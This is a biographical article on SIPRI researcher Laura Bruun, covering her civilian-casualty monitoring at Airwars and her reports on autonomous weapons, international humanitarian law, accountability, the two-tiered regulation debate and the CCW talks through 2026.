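# Laura Bruun: Career and Work on Military AI and International Law

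## Education and civilian-casualty monitoring before SIPRI

Laura Bruun is a Danish researcher who studies how autonomous weapons and military artificial intelligence (AI) affect compliance with the laws of war. She is a senior researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), according to her author page on the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) blog. She previously worked in human rights and monitored civilian casualties.

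SIPRI was founded in 1966 and is based in Solna, next to Stockholm. According to the EU Non-proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute*, it is an independent institute that uses open sources to study conflict, armaments, arms control and disarmament, and provides data and recommendations to policymakers, journalists and the public. Bruun is part of its Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme. SIPRI lists the programme's subjects as including how international law, arms control and responsible research might govern the risks of AI.

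### The laws of war and the weapons she studies

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the laws of war, is the set of treaty and customary rules that limit how parties may fight an armed conflict and protect people who take no part in the fighting. Three of its rules govern attacks. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to avoid or reduce civilian harm, such as checking who is at the target. Civilian deaths alone do not prove a breach of any of these rules, because the tests depend largely on what the attacker knew, expected and did beforehand. People outside the military can often establish that civilians died, but it is much harder for them to find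 out what the commander knew.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. An example is a munition that a crew launches over an area and that then finds and strikes a radar on its own. A decision-support system is software, often using AI, that helps people decide on targets or other military actions but does not itself apply force. For example, a program might rank possible targets for an officer, who then decides whether to strike.

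States negotiate over autonomous weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts or bans particular kinds of arms. These CCW talks do not cover decision-support systems. By June 2024 they had gone on for more than a decade, as Bruun noted on the ICRC blog.

### Copenhagen, Egypt, Jordan and London

Bruun has a BA in Arabic and Middle Eastern Studies from the University of Copenhagen and an MA in International Security and Law from the University of Southern Denmark, according to her SIPRI staff page, *Laura Bruun*. Her languages are Danish, English and Arabic. She has lived in Egypt and Jordan, working on human rights issues in the Middle East and North Africa. SIPRI names no employer for that work and gives no dates for it or for the degrees, so their order is unclear.

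Bruun worked at Airwars, a not-for-profit organisation that records civilian harm from air and artillery strikes and has its London office at Goldsmiths, University of London. According to SIPRI and her Just Security author biography, she monitored and assessed reports of civilian casualties from US and Russian airstrikes in Syria and Iraq. The United States led a coalition against the Islamic State group in both countries, and Russia had been bombing in Syria since September 2015 in support of the Assad government.

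The earliest dated record of Bruun at Airwars is from 10 May 2019, when the organisation published its assessment for March and credited her and 16 others with "conflict monitoring and assessments" (Airwars 2019). She may well have started earlier. The March caseload closely matches the job description: 15 reported casualty events in Syria linked to the Coalition, 20 linked to Russia, and one in Iraq. The credits do not show who assessed which incident, so none of the gradings below can be attributed to her personally.

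### How Airwars grades an incident

Airwars researchers start with what people near a strike have published. According to Airwars' *Methodology*, they check local-language news and social media every day, including residents' groups, YouTube footage and Facebook pages that commemorate people as martyrs. Many of the Syrian and Iraqi sources publish in Arabic. The researchers sometimes link to militant propaganda, which they label as propaganda, and they archive every report permanently.

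The second step is to compare these claims with what the militaries have announced. This is difficult because a single declared "strike" could mean one aircraft hitting one vehicle, or several aircraft dropping dozens of weapons on a compound. The Coalition generally gave only the largest population centre as the location, and Russia only the governorate. In December 2018, the Coalition stopped publishing the locations and dates of its strikes, a change that Airwars' *Annual Report 2019* criticises at some length. As a result, researchers could do much less of this comparison in the one year for which Bruun's work at Airwars is on record.

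With the claims and the military record side by side, researchers assign a provisional grade.

| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | A specific belligerent has accepted responsibility for the deaths or injuries |
| Fair | Two or more credible sources, with likely or confirmed military action nearby on that date |
| Weak | A single source, though often with victims' details or images |
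| Contested | Competing claims about who was responsible |
| Discounted | The dead were combatants, another party was probably responsible, or civilians probably came to no harm |

Airwars has a sixth category for strikes with no reported civilian harm, which it uses mainly for US counter-terrorism operations. The team also locates each strike as precisely as it can. To classify a location as "exact", researchers need images that show the damage there, even if a report names a particular school.

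The grades measure the quality of the public evidence, so a claim with a low grade can still be true. In March 2019 the Coalition conceded that it had injured two civilians at Rawa, Iraq, in September 2017. Airwars had graded that report weak because it came from one local source and gave no casualty figure. Researchers could also reject detailed claims. One entry in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* includes victims' names and local accusations against the Coalition, but is graded "discounted".

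### Baghouz, March 2019

The largest incident in the assessment that credits Bruun took place at Baghouz, in eastern Syria, on 18 and 19 March 2019. Baghouz was the last territory ISIS held, and Kurdish-led forces were taking it with Coalition air support. Thousands of civilians, many of them relatives of ISIS members, had been sheltering in a camp there.

Local accounts differed widely. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights reported 200 dead, including 160 civilians, 45 of them children. A little-known outlet called Nors for Studies reported 300. The Syrian Network for Human Rights reported only "tens" of deaths over four days and said it could not establish the details. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* gathers these claims under one incident code. At the time, Airwars published a range of 160 to 300 civilians killed.

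Airwars almost certainly first graded the incident "fair". It gave that grade to 12 of the month's 15 Baghouz events and estimated that between 268 and 752 civilians had probably died in those 12 alone. It attributed the steep rise over February's minimum of 76 to this incident, which makes sense only if the incident was one of the 12.

On 31 May 2019 the Coalition assessed the claim, which Airwars had referred to it, as "non-credible", saying the report had too little information on time, location and details. In November 2021 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, publicly acknowledged the strikes for the first time, after *New York Times* reporters had sent it their findings, as Just Security's *Centcom's Full Statement on Baghuz Strike* recounts. The command put the death toll at 80: 16 fighters, four civilians and 60 people it could not classify, partly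 because women and children in ISIS sometimes took up arms. Airwars now grades the incident confirmed, which settles who carried out the strikes, but its range of 4 to 300 civilian deaths leaves the civilian toll about as uncertain as it was in 2019.

The argument that followed involved all three rules on attacks. On precautions, Central Command told the *Times* that the officer who approved the strike had relied on a drone with a standard-definition camera and had seen no civilians, and that no better drone was in the area. The newspaper's sources described a high-definition drone that was streaming images of women and children to an operations centre in Qatar. On proportionality, the command called the strike proportional and an act of self-defence. Whether the strike complied with the rule of distinction depends on who the 60 people not classified as civilians or fighters were.

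A staff of 20 went through 124 documents and 29 hours of video for the Department of the Army review that began in November 2021. The review raised the number of fighters killed to 52, kept the number of civilians killed at four, and found no violation of the law of war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon investigation of 2019 Syrian strike concludes with no disciplinary action*. By this account, the ground commander had repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were in the strike area. Human Rights Watch (2022) objected that the Pentagon had released only a summary, that the inquiry lacked information from witnesses, and that it had used an "overly elastic definition of combatants". The last objection seems the most serious, since reclassifying people from the unclassified group as fighters would keep the civilian toll at four.

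An incident at Baghouz three days earlier had no similar follow-up. Local sources reported that five civilians died, three of them children. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* grades the claim "fair". The Coalition dismissed it in July 2019 for the same reason, a lack of information on time and place.

### The dispute over the counts

Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the Coalition in 2017, wrote that Airwars' assertions were "often unsupported by fact" and only strengthened ISIS's hold on civilians. Monitoring groups replied that US personnel very rarely interviewed survivors or witnesses and tended to concede only the deaths that their own intelligence feeds could show, according to The Intercept's *Coalition Airstrikes in Raqqa Killed at Least 1600 Civilians* (2019). By the end of 2019, the Coalition accepted that it had killed at least 1,347 civilians in Iraq and Syria since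 2014, while Airwars put the minimum at 8,252.

Townsend had a point about method, since Airwars works mostly from a distance and concedes that it often cannot verify claims any further. According to Airwars' report, the Coalition assessed 174 Airwars referrals in 2019 and accepted 34 as credible, about a fifth. But the Coalition judged claims "non-credible" based on the information available to it, and the claims it rejected that year included the Baghouz strike.

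When investigators were able to visit strike sites, they found large numbers of deaths that the Coalition had not admitted. In March 2017 a Coalition strike hit the Al Badiya school near Raqqa, which was housing displaced families. Townsend maintained that the dead were the roughly 30 ISIS fighters his forces had expected to find there. Human Rights Watch researchers later visited the site and named at least 40 civilians killed. In June 2018 the Coalition conceded 40 deaths, according to the entry in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, but still held that its forces had taken "all feasible precautions" and complied with the law. For the 2017 battle of Raqqa, Amnesty International researchers visited more than 200 strike sites, interviewed over 400 witnesses and survivors, and combined their findings with Airwars' data. They counted at least 1,600 civilian deaths, when the Coalition had admitted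 159. These cases make it hard to believe that the Coalition's total was close to complete, though they don't validate every Airwars estimate, and the upper ends of its ranges remain very uncertain.

Airwars took no position on whether individual strikes were lawful. Its director, Chris Woods, wrote in the 2019 report that the organisation looked at all civilian harm, not only possible violations of the laws of war, and that this had made it easier to work with militaries.

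### The 2019 annual report and her departure

Bruun's name appears once more, in February 2020, among 19 people who assisted with Airwars' *Annual report for 2019*, written by its research manager, Alex Hopkins (2020). Airwars found that local sources alleged at least 2,214 civilian deaths from international military actions in Syria, Iraq, Libya and Somalia in 2019, 42% below the minimum for 2018. Both figures are minimum counts of alleged deaths, not verified ones.

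Hopkins attributed the fall largely to the end, in March, of the Coalition's campaign against ISIS-held territory. In Airwars' full report, however, the larger drop was in the minimum alleged toll from Russian strikes in support of the Assad government, which fell from 2,169 to 1,099, while the Coalition's fell from 846 to 467. In Libya the toll rose by 720% after the Libyan National Army attacked Tripoli in April. Airwars reported that, by local accounts, Turkey's October offensive in northern Syria and Kurdish counterfire together killed between 246 and 314 civilians.

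The following year's edition, Airwars' *Annual report 2020*, ends with a list of everyone who contributed research, assessments, analysis or geolocation during 2020. It includes several colleagues from the March 2019 credits, and even the two people on work placements that year, but not Bruun. She would probably be on the list if she had worked there for much of 2020, so she most likely left around the end of 2019 or soon after. Neither Airwars nor SIPRI gives a date or a reason for the move. By November 2020 SIPRI had published *Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which she co-wrote with three others.

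## First SIPRI reports on autonomous weapons and the laws of war, 2021–2023

### Arrival at SIPRI and co-authors

Bruun joined SIPRI in 2020, according to the author notes in Bruun, Bo and Goussac's *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023). She presumably joined before November, when the institute published the report on responsible military AI that she co-wrote. Her earliest post on record is research assistant, her title in Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021). By March 2023 she was a researcher.

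Bruun had already studied a related subject before she moved from Airwars to SIPRI. Her master's thesis examined what remote warfare means for the protection of civilians, using the US targeting process in the air campaign against the Islamic State group as its case. She had therefore studied how the US military chose its targets as well as what local people reported afterwards.

She wrote the three reports of these years with three colleagues:

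- Vincent Boulanin is a political scientist with a doctorate from the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales in Paris. He joined SIPRI in 2014 and now directs its Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme, according to his profile at HCSS, a think tank in The Hague. He started following the UN debate on autonomous weapons in 2014 and found it full of misconceptions about the technology, as he said in European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion* (2019).
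- Netta Goussac is an Australian international lawyer. She worked for the Australian government's Office of International Law from 2007 to 2014 and then for the ICRC until 2020, when she joined SIPRI as an associate senior researcher. In 2023 she was also special counsel at a law firm, Lexbridge Lawyers. SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence* page lists her as a senior researcher in the same programme as Bruun.
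- Marta Bo is an Italian specialist in international criminal law, an associate senior researcher at SIPRI and a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague. She trains judges and prosecutors, and in July 2022 she finished a four-year project in Geneva on autonomous weapons and war crimes.

### The 2021 report: how much must a person decide?

In 2019 the states in the CCW talks agreed that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, but not on how much of an attack a person has to decide. Boulanin and colleagues took up that question in a one-year project, which followed a SIPRI study with the ICRC on human control. The main concern in that study, Boulanin told SIPRI, was that the environment triggers the weapon and the user neither knows nor chooses the specific target.

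The researchers read state submissions and legal literature, and in June 2020 they held online discussions with experts under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not identify the speaker. They called the work a mapping exercise and took no position on what new rules states should adopt. The Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries funded it.

They began with the limits that already exist. IHL outlaws any weapon that a treaty specifically bans, that by its nature causes unnecessary suffering or cannot distinguish military targets from civilians, or that can be expected to do widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage. An autonomous weapon that clears these hurdles must still meet the rules on attacks every time someone uses it. From this the authors derived three conditions for lawful use:

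1. People must be able to foresee the weapon's effects reliably. They may be unable to if the weapon goes on learning after deployment, if nobody has tested it properly, or if its surroundings are themselves unpredictable.
2. They must be able to run the weapon within the rules on attacks, for example by limiting its targets or its area of operation.
3. They must be able to trace what the weapon did back to the people responsible.

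The authors found no general answer in IHL to how much human involvement these conditions require. The answer depends largely on whether IHL regulates only effects. If it does, a military may use any mix of people and machines so long as the expected and actual results are lawful. But IHL may also require people to make certain judgements themselves, in which case some human involvement would be necessary however well the machine performed.

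To make the disagreement more precise, the report sorted it into who, what, when and where, and listed questions for governments, such as whether one commander must be responsible for the decision to use the weapon or several people can share that responsibility, and how long before an attack they may make the required judgements. It recommended that states discuss these points in more depth, share practical measures for complying with the law, and spell out their ethical assumptions. The last recommendation seems the most useful. A state that wants human control because machines make mistakes might drop the demand once the machines improve, but a state that wants it on principle would not.

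In November 2021 Bruun published the first of her four posts on the ICRC blog. It addressed the June report's central question of how far the law settles what role people must have when an autonomous weapon uses force.

### The 2022 report: who answers for a violation?

Bo, Bruun and Boulanin examined the third condition, tracing, in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022). States had agreed that machines cannot be accountable for violations, but had said little about how to hold people accountable in practice. Bo was the lead author. The team held an online workshop in February 2022 and interviewed government representatives and legal scholars.

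They examined two legal routes. The first, state responsibility, applies when an act or omission attributable to a state breaches one of its international obligations. This includes every rule of IHL that binds the state, even peacetime duties such as training troops in the law. The second, criminal prosecution of individuals, covers only serious violations that amount to war crimes, and prosecutors have to prove a guilty state of mind as well as the act.

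The hardest cases are those in which an autonomous weapon kills civilians and nobody intended it. The United States has argued in the CCW talks that unintended harm from an accident or equipment malfunction is not in itself a violation. Switzerland has argued that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts and the resulting harm, even when the cause is a malfunction. The general law of state responsibility does not settle this, because whether fault matters depends on the underlying rule. Here the rule is distinction, which forbids making civilians "the object of attack". Some lawyers think this covers only deliberate attacks on civilians, though an attacker who was reckless about whether a target was civilian might still breach the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

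Criminal law leaves larger gaps. Under Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains most of the rules on attacks, an unlawful attack on civilians is a war crime only if it kills or injures someone. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, has no such requirement. Neither treaty defines a specific crime for attacks that are indiscriminate because they fail to distinguish civilian from military targets, and failing to take precautions is not a war crime. It is also unclear whether someone who sees an autonomous weapon going wrong, and could stop it but doesn't, has committed a crime. The states negotiating the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about failures to act. A careless commander might therefore escape prosecution even when the state is responsible.

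Developers complicate both routes because choices they made years earlier help determine what the weapon hits. A private programmer's conduct counts as the state's only if the state instructed, directed or controlled it, or later adopted it. Even so, a state could be responsible for its own failures, such as skipping a required legal review of the weapon. Bo and colleagues did not cover the liability of companies.

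Evidence is another problem. After the Baghouz strike, outsiders could not establish what the approving officer had been able to see. Autonomous weapons might make such inquiries easier, because they can keep digital logs, or harder, because nobody may be able to explain why the software chose a target. In *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability*, Boulanin and Bo (2023) argued that any ban should cover technical features that make it impossible to trace the cause of an incident, possibly including unexplainable machine learning. That would be a demanding rule because, by their own account, the machine learning then used in target recognition was not explainable.

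The 2022 report's first recommendation was that states work out who must do what, when and where in using these weapons. It also recommended that governments exchange information on how they review weapons and investigate incidents, and that they identify concrete limits and requirements, which could help define a two-tiered approach. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS concludes 2022 work*, the CCW expert group's report that year affirmed that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits involving such weapons. This restates the existing principle and leaves open when a malfunction is a wrongful act.

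### The 2023 report: one attack under three rules

Bruun, Bo and Goussac wrote the third report, on what IHL permits, prohibits and requires, with Bruun as first author. They drew on state submissions and a two-day workshop in Stockholm in November 2022 with 27 legal experts from governments, international organisations and universities. The British foreign ministry funded it. They acknowledged that some smaller governments had been unable to send a legal adviser and that the discussion was only in English.

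A hypothetical example, not taken from the report, illustrates the implications of its findings. A crew launches a munition that circles over farmland for two hours and strikes any air-defence radar its software recognises. The crew knows the area, but not how many radars are in it or where they are.

Under the principle of distinction, the crew must direct the attack at a specific military objective. There was broad agreement that a weapon that cannot be directed in this way, such as one that "targets everything that moves", is unlawful. An air-defence radar is a relatively easy target to justify because it is military by nature, whereas a bridge or public building may be a lawful target one day and not the next. Attacks on people are harder still to justify, since the weapon would have to recognise someone who is surrendering or wounded. The ICRC and several states want to prohibit weapons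 that attack people.

Experts disagree over whether "any radar in this area" is specific enough. Some accepted a class of targets. The United States maintains that a commander may use an autonomous function to attack targets the commander did not know of when activating the weapon. Other experts pointed out that Additional Protocol I forbids attackers to treat several separate military objectives as one. But that provision concerns bombardment of towns, villages and similar concentrations of civilians, so it would matter much less over farmland than over a city.

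IHL also sets no minimum accuracy for weapons. Bo and colleagues asked in 2022 whether a weapon that misidentifies its target 5% of the time is indiscriminate, and concluded that nobody could answer the question in the abstract.

**Proportionality.** The crew must not attack if it expects excessive civilian harm, but it does not know whether a radar stands in an empty field or beside a farmhouse. The United States and the United Kingdom hold that people can make this judgement well in advance if the technology and circumstances allow. Others argue that what is "excessive" depends on the situation, and that the judgement remains valid only if someone makes it reasonably close to the attack. A launch might well be acceptable under both views if the flight lasts two hours and the crew has just surveyed the land, but the two sides would disagree sharply about a munition that could wait for a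 week.

A few states and experts saw no legal obstacle to software that calculates parts of the assessment, such as expected civilian losses. Several workshop participants replied that someone would first have to assign numbers to the values involved, which in practice means deciding, for example, how many civilian deaths would be acceptable in order to destroy a radar.

**Precautions.** Everyone who plans or decides on an attack must take feasible precautions, and must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Nobody at the workshop seems to have contested this, but states disagree about what it requires after launch, for example if a family stops its car next to the radar an hour later. Several states infer from the duty to cancel that a person must stay involved while the weapon is operating. Germany has argued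 that people need not exercise physical control at all times and that a weapon may lawfully deactivate itself. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol somewhat supports the stricter view, since it calls for even greater caution when attackers cannot see the target directly.

It is also unclear when the attack begins. The United States considers that activating a weapon might not be an attack, while some participants insisted that "every shot is an attack". Each new attack requires a new legal assessment and new precautions, so if the munition can destroy three radars, the crew must make either one assessment or three, depending on what counts as an attack.

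Finally, suppose the munition hits a civilian weather radar by mistake. Bruun and colleagues reported an emerging view that an unintended incident is not a violation if nobody intended or foresaw the error and the attacker had taken due care. This view is closer to the American position than to the Swiss one. But no one had defined due care, so much of the 2022 dispute would become an argument about what the crew should have known and checked.

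The report mainly recommended that states work through concrete scenarios of this kind, varying the weapon, target and surroundings. States could use the scenarios to identify prohibited designs and uses, specify what the people involved must know and do, and separate legal limits from ethical or military ones. The advice is sensible, though scenarios will expose some disagreements without resolving them. The American and German positions are already fairly specific, and other states still reject them.

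The evidence for agreement is weaker than the evidence for disagreement. Governments' positions come mostly from public documents, but many of the claims about common ground rest on what "several" or "most" unnamed workshop participants thought, which readers cannot check.

### Is existing law enough?

The debate over whether autonomous weapons can comply with international humanitarian law (IHL) began before Bruun joined SIPRI. In 2012 Human Rights Watch argued that fully autonomous weapons, which it called "killer robots", would not comply with IHL. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman replied in 2013 that the laws of war could work where a ban would not (Hollis 2017). Schmitt and Thurnher also responded to Human Rights Watch in *Out of the loop*, arguing that such weapons are not unlawful in themselves.

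Critics of autonomous weapons argue that machines will break the rules. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, also argued that nobody might be accountable when they do. They wanted a legal instrument, perhaps a new CCW protocol, that would require meaningful human control. In March 2022 a group of states including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines proposed a roadmap towards such a protocol.

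Defenders of existing law can reasonably reply to the first objection that machine recognition may improve until it matches or surpasses human recognition, as some experts at the Stockholm workshop expected. That does not answer those who think the law requires a human judgement regardless of accuracy. Better technology therefore cannot settle the central issue, which is the choice Boulanin and colleagues identified in 2021 between a law that governs only effects and one that also prescribes who must judge.

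Bruun and her co-authors took a position between the two camps. They found that IHL already prohibits some autonomous weapons and some uses of others, which counts against the idea of a legal vacuum. They also found that states disagree about what the same rules require, but they declined to say whether a new treaty should resolve this. Their findings support clarifying the law more than leaving it as it is. For example, if one government counts a launch as a single attack and another counts it as three, they are applying different standards under the same treaty. But the findings fall well short of showing that a ban is necessary. Bruun and her co-authors acknowledged that many of these uncertainties are older than autonomous weapons, and that some states value open-ended rules for the flexibility they give commanders.

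The ICRC wants binding rules that would restrict attacks on people and require human supervision, predictability and traceability, according to the Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) takes the position that IHL already requires people to make assessments specific to the context of an attack. The March 2026 version describes autonomous weapons already in use against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. Bruun and her colleagues found the least disagreement about these uses. The ICRC warns that militaries are loosening the constraints on where they use such weapons and against what targets.

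## From rules for autonomous weapons to bias and targeting software, 2024–2025

### A new programme name and a new co-author

Bruun's programme at SIPRI was previously called emerging military and security technologies. The exact date of the change is unclear, but the new name, Governance of Artificial Intelligence, was in use by August 2024, when it appeared in the author note of Bruun's *Towards a Two-tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024). SIPRI still uses the old name for a wider research area that also covers cybersecurity, 3D printing and quantum technologies, according to its *Emerging military and security technologies*.

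In the summer of 2024 Bruun was still writing about rules for autonomous weapons, but over the next year she wrote mostly about software that helps people choose targets and about bias in military AI. She wrote two of these later papers with Alexander Blanchard, a senior researcher in the programme. He had been the Digital Ethics Fellow of Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, according to the author note to his *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues argued that states need a shared way of assessing the risks of these weapons.

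### Testing the two-tiered approach

A two-tiered approach would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. By 2024 a growing number of states in the CCW talks supported this structure but disagreed about what belonged in each tier. In the version Bruun worked with, the first tier bans types and uses that would be unlawful in all circumstances, and the second sets limits and requirements for all others.

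The 2023 report had urged states to work through concrete scenarios. In January 2024 SIPRI tried this in Stockholm with 22 experts, among them military lawyers and government advisers from six continents. They assessed two fictional munitions, the Alpha-100, which targets vehicles, and the Beta-100, which targets people. Both circle over an area, pick a target and strike it, and no operator can intervene if communications fail. SIPRI varied the target, the surroundings and the software, and asked each time whether the weapon should be prohibited and, if not, what controls it needed.

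| Scenario | How participants judged it |
|---|---|
| Tanks in an area without civilians; up to two hours' flight; 85% accuracy | Most tolerated it |
| Tanks, using machine learning; 95% accuracy; civilians possibly present | About half rejected any use of machine learning to recognise targets |
| Pick-up trucks with gun turrets; 88% accuracy; civilians possibly present | All wanted much stricter controls; more than half would never allow such targets |
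| Armed, uniformed soldiers in trenches; up to 20 minutes' flight | Evenly split |
| Civilians taking part in the fighting, identified partly by an "offensive posture" | All rejected it |

**The first tier** would probably be short. Bruun found support for banning weapons whose behaviour and effects people cannot reasonably anticipate, control and trace. But participants came close to general agreement on only one technical feature, online learning, in which the software keeps changing how it recognises targets after launch. They also agreed that a weapon with an accuracy of 50% or less would probably be indiscriminate in any setting. Many thought even 85% was too low in any setting, yet most tolerated the basic Alpha-100. These answers are hard to reconcile and may have depended on which feature the question singled out.

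The second tier would hold most of the detail. Users would have to know what triggers the weapon and how often it fails in different conditions. They would also need up-to-date knowledge of the target area and how civilians move around it. States would have to give everyone involved a clear role, including the programmers and the people who label training data.

Participants also saw reasons to limit combinations of features. Bruun sorted the sources of unpredictability into the target, the environment and the system. Most participants could accept one unpredictable element but objected to two. Most would probably have accepted the earlier example of a munition that hunts radars over farmland if the fields were empty and its software followed fixed rules. They would probably have objected if people lived nearby and the munition used machine learning, even though a radar is plainly a military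 target.

States dispute several points that the exercise did not settle:

- **People as targets.** Austria and Palestine share the ICRC's wish to bar autonomous weapons from attacking people. Half the participants would have barred the Beta-100 from the trenches, many because it might kill soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. Others replied that users make that assessment when they activate the weapon, and that the law tolerates some delay before the strike.
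- **Civilians nearby.** Costa Rica, Pakistan, Palestine and the ICRC want to keep these weapons away from civilians. The United States has called such a restriction potentially "counterproductive from a humanitarian perspective", since an accurate weapon with a small warhead might do less harm than the alternative.
- **Supervision.** As in 2023, there was no agreement on whether a person must be able to intervene after launch.
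- **Tracing.** Austria wants users to be able to trace the outcome of an attack back to human decisions. The United States replies that IHL contains no such requirement.

Bruun proposed basing both tiers on human agency, meaning people's ability to reasonably anticipate and control what the weapon does. Nearly all participants accepted this starting point, but the word "reasonably" leaves open most of what states disagree about. Some participants thought a user could exercise control by choosing the area and flight time well, while others thought control meant being able to intervene.

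She acknowledged the method's weaknesses. Most participants were IHL lawyers, and they often invoked ethics to justify a ban without explaining their ethical arguments. She recommended that states spell these out, much as the 2021 report had.

### Lessons from mines, lasers and incendiary weapons

Two months before the report came out, Bruun published *Reinventing the wheel?* on the ICRC blog, drawing three lessons from older arms control agreements.

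1. **A ban does not need a clearly defined class of weapons.** India has argued that states cannot regulate what they have not defined. Pakistan and Palestine disagree, partly because autonomy is a capability that engineers can add to many existing weapons. Bruun pointed out that states have banned weapons by physical description, but also by function, effect or use. The rules on mines, for instance, cover devices that the presence or contact of a person sets off. She thought functions the most promising basis here, and suggested banning autonomous functions that leave users without the necessary control over targeting.
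2. **Restrictions can clarify what IHL already requires.** The duty to take feasible precautions is vague, but the CCW protocol on mines turns it into specific tasks, such as marking and fencing mined areas. A second tier could do the same for autonomous weapons.
3. **An agreement can go beyond IHL if states want it to.** States restricted anti-personnel mines partly because they considered them inhumane. Bruun called this point more of a reminder than a lesson, because military interests had shaped the final agreements more than anything else. The CCW's outright bans mostly cover weapons that armies did not want anyway, such as blinding lasers. When states could not agree on mines and cluster munitions by consensus, supporters of a ban negotiated treaties elsewhere.

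The first two lessons are useful replies to objections often raised in Geneva. The third is a warning about the forum, and it has proved largely correct.

### Objections to a two-tiered instrument

Bruun conceded that the points no state disputes mostly restate existing IHL. This partly supports the objection that the first tier would add nothing because it would ban only what is already unlawful. The best reply is her second lesson, because a written list of limits would narrow the differences in how states apply the same rules. But that argument supports the second tier much more than the first.

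The Stockholm exercise partly answers another objection, that nobody can fix limits in advance because everything depends on context. Participants who refused to ban a feature outright could often say which combinations worried them. Existing protocols already restrict combinations, such as dropping incendiary weapons from the air on military targets among civilians.

The American objection on humanitarian grounds is harder to dismiss, because a flat ban on use near civilians would sometimes rule out the less harmful weapon. Some participants answered that such cases are too rare to justify the general risk, but this is an empirical claim that the exercise could not test. Limits on area, duration and type of target would avoid the problem but would rely on commanders' judgement.

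Opponents of autonomous weapons worry instead that regulating some of them makes those weapons look acceptable. Bruun listed this among the risks of scenario exercises, and it applies equally to a second tier. But armies already use such weapons, so leaving them out of an agreement would not eliminate them.

*Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* notes that most states taking part in the CCW talks want to negotiate binding rules based on a two-tiered approach. But the talks work by consensus, so a majority is not enough.

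### The CCW talks up to December 2026

In September 2025, Bruun's colleagues Blanchard and Goussac examined the diplomatic options in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025). They thanked Bruun for her advice and cited her 2024 report. They interviewed officials from every UN regional group in confidence and found that governments weigh many considerations, such as timing, forum and legal status, but rarely voice them in the talks, so the debate can look like a simple choice between a treaty and no treaty.

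They advised states that want any kind of agreement to build on the "rolling text", a draft that the CCW expert group had been revising since 2024. It covers prohibitions, restrictions and accountability, but leaves its legal status open. In September 2025, 39 CCW parties and three observer states declared the draft a sufficient basis for completing the group's task. States had also begun discussing autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly in New York, and the UN secretary-general had called for a treaty by 2026. According to the interviewees, supporters of a treaty kept the New York discussions modest to avoid losing a small group of mostly Western states that accept only the CCW as a forum.

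The expert group's mandate ran out at the end of 2026, and the CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what should follow. On the first day, Russia held up proceedings in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). By the halfway point, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for such a treaty.

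The conference ended on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate legally binding rules. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and is to recommend whether the result should be binding, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

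As of December 2026, there is no protocol on autonomous weapons and no agreement to negotiate one. The new wording is a small advance because it gives the group the task of producing an instrument, but a single state can still block that instrument or insist that it be non-binding. Supporters of a treaty have stayed in Geneva to keep the reluctant states on board, but they have not yet secured one. The mine and cluster munition treaties that Bruun cited in 2024 are the obvious precedents for negotiating elsewhere.

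### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems compared

Reports that Israel was using AI to suggest targets in Gaza drew attention to decision-support systems, which the CCW talks do not cover. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) asked whether states should address these systems and autonomous weapons together.

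They divided targeting into four phases: setting objectives, identifying targets, carrying out the attack and assessing the result. An autonomous weapon operates only in the third. Decision-support software can be useful in all four, although using it to set objectives is still mostly an aspiration. One program might list suspects by comparing people's habits with those of known fighters. Another, such as the Israeli system reportedly named "Where's Daddy?", alerts operators when a chosen person's phone reaches a particular place.

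Autonomous weapons and targeting software can both fail in conditions they were not designed for, and users may be unable to tell why. The same IHL rules on attacks apply to both, and both make it harder to establish who was responsible.

Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ mainly in how a mistake leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same error, a person still has to believe the output and act on it. The legal problem therefore differs too. The user of an autonomous weapon makes a judgement before launch, and that judgement may go out of date. An officer using decision-support software makes the judgement with its help, so the legal question is how far the officer may rely on it.

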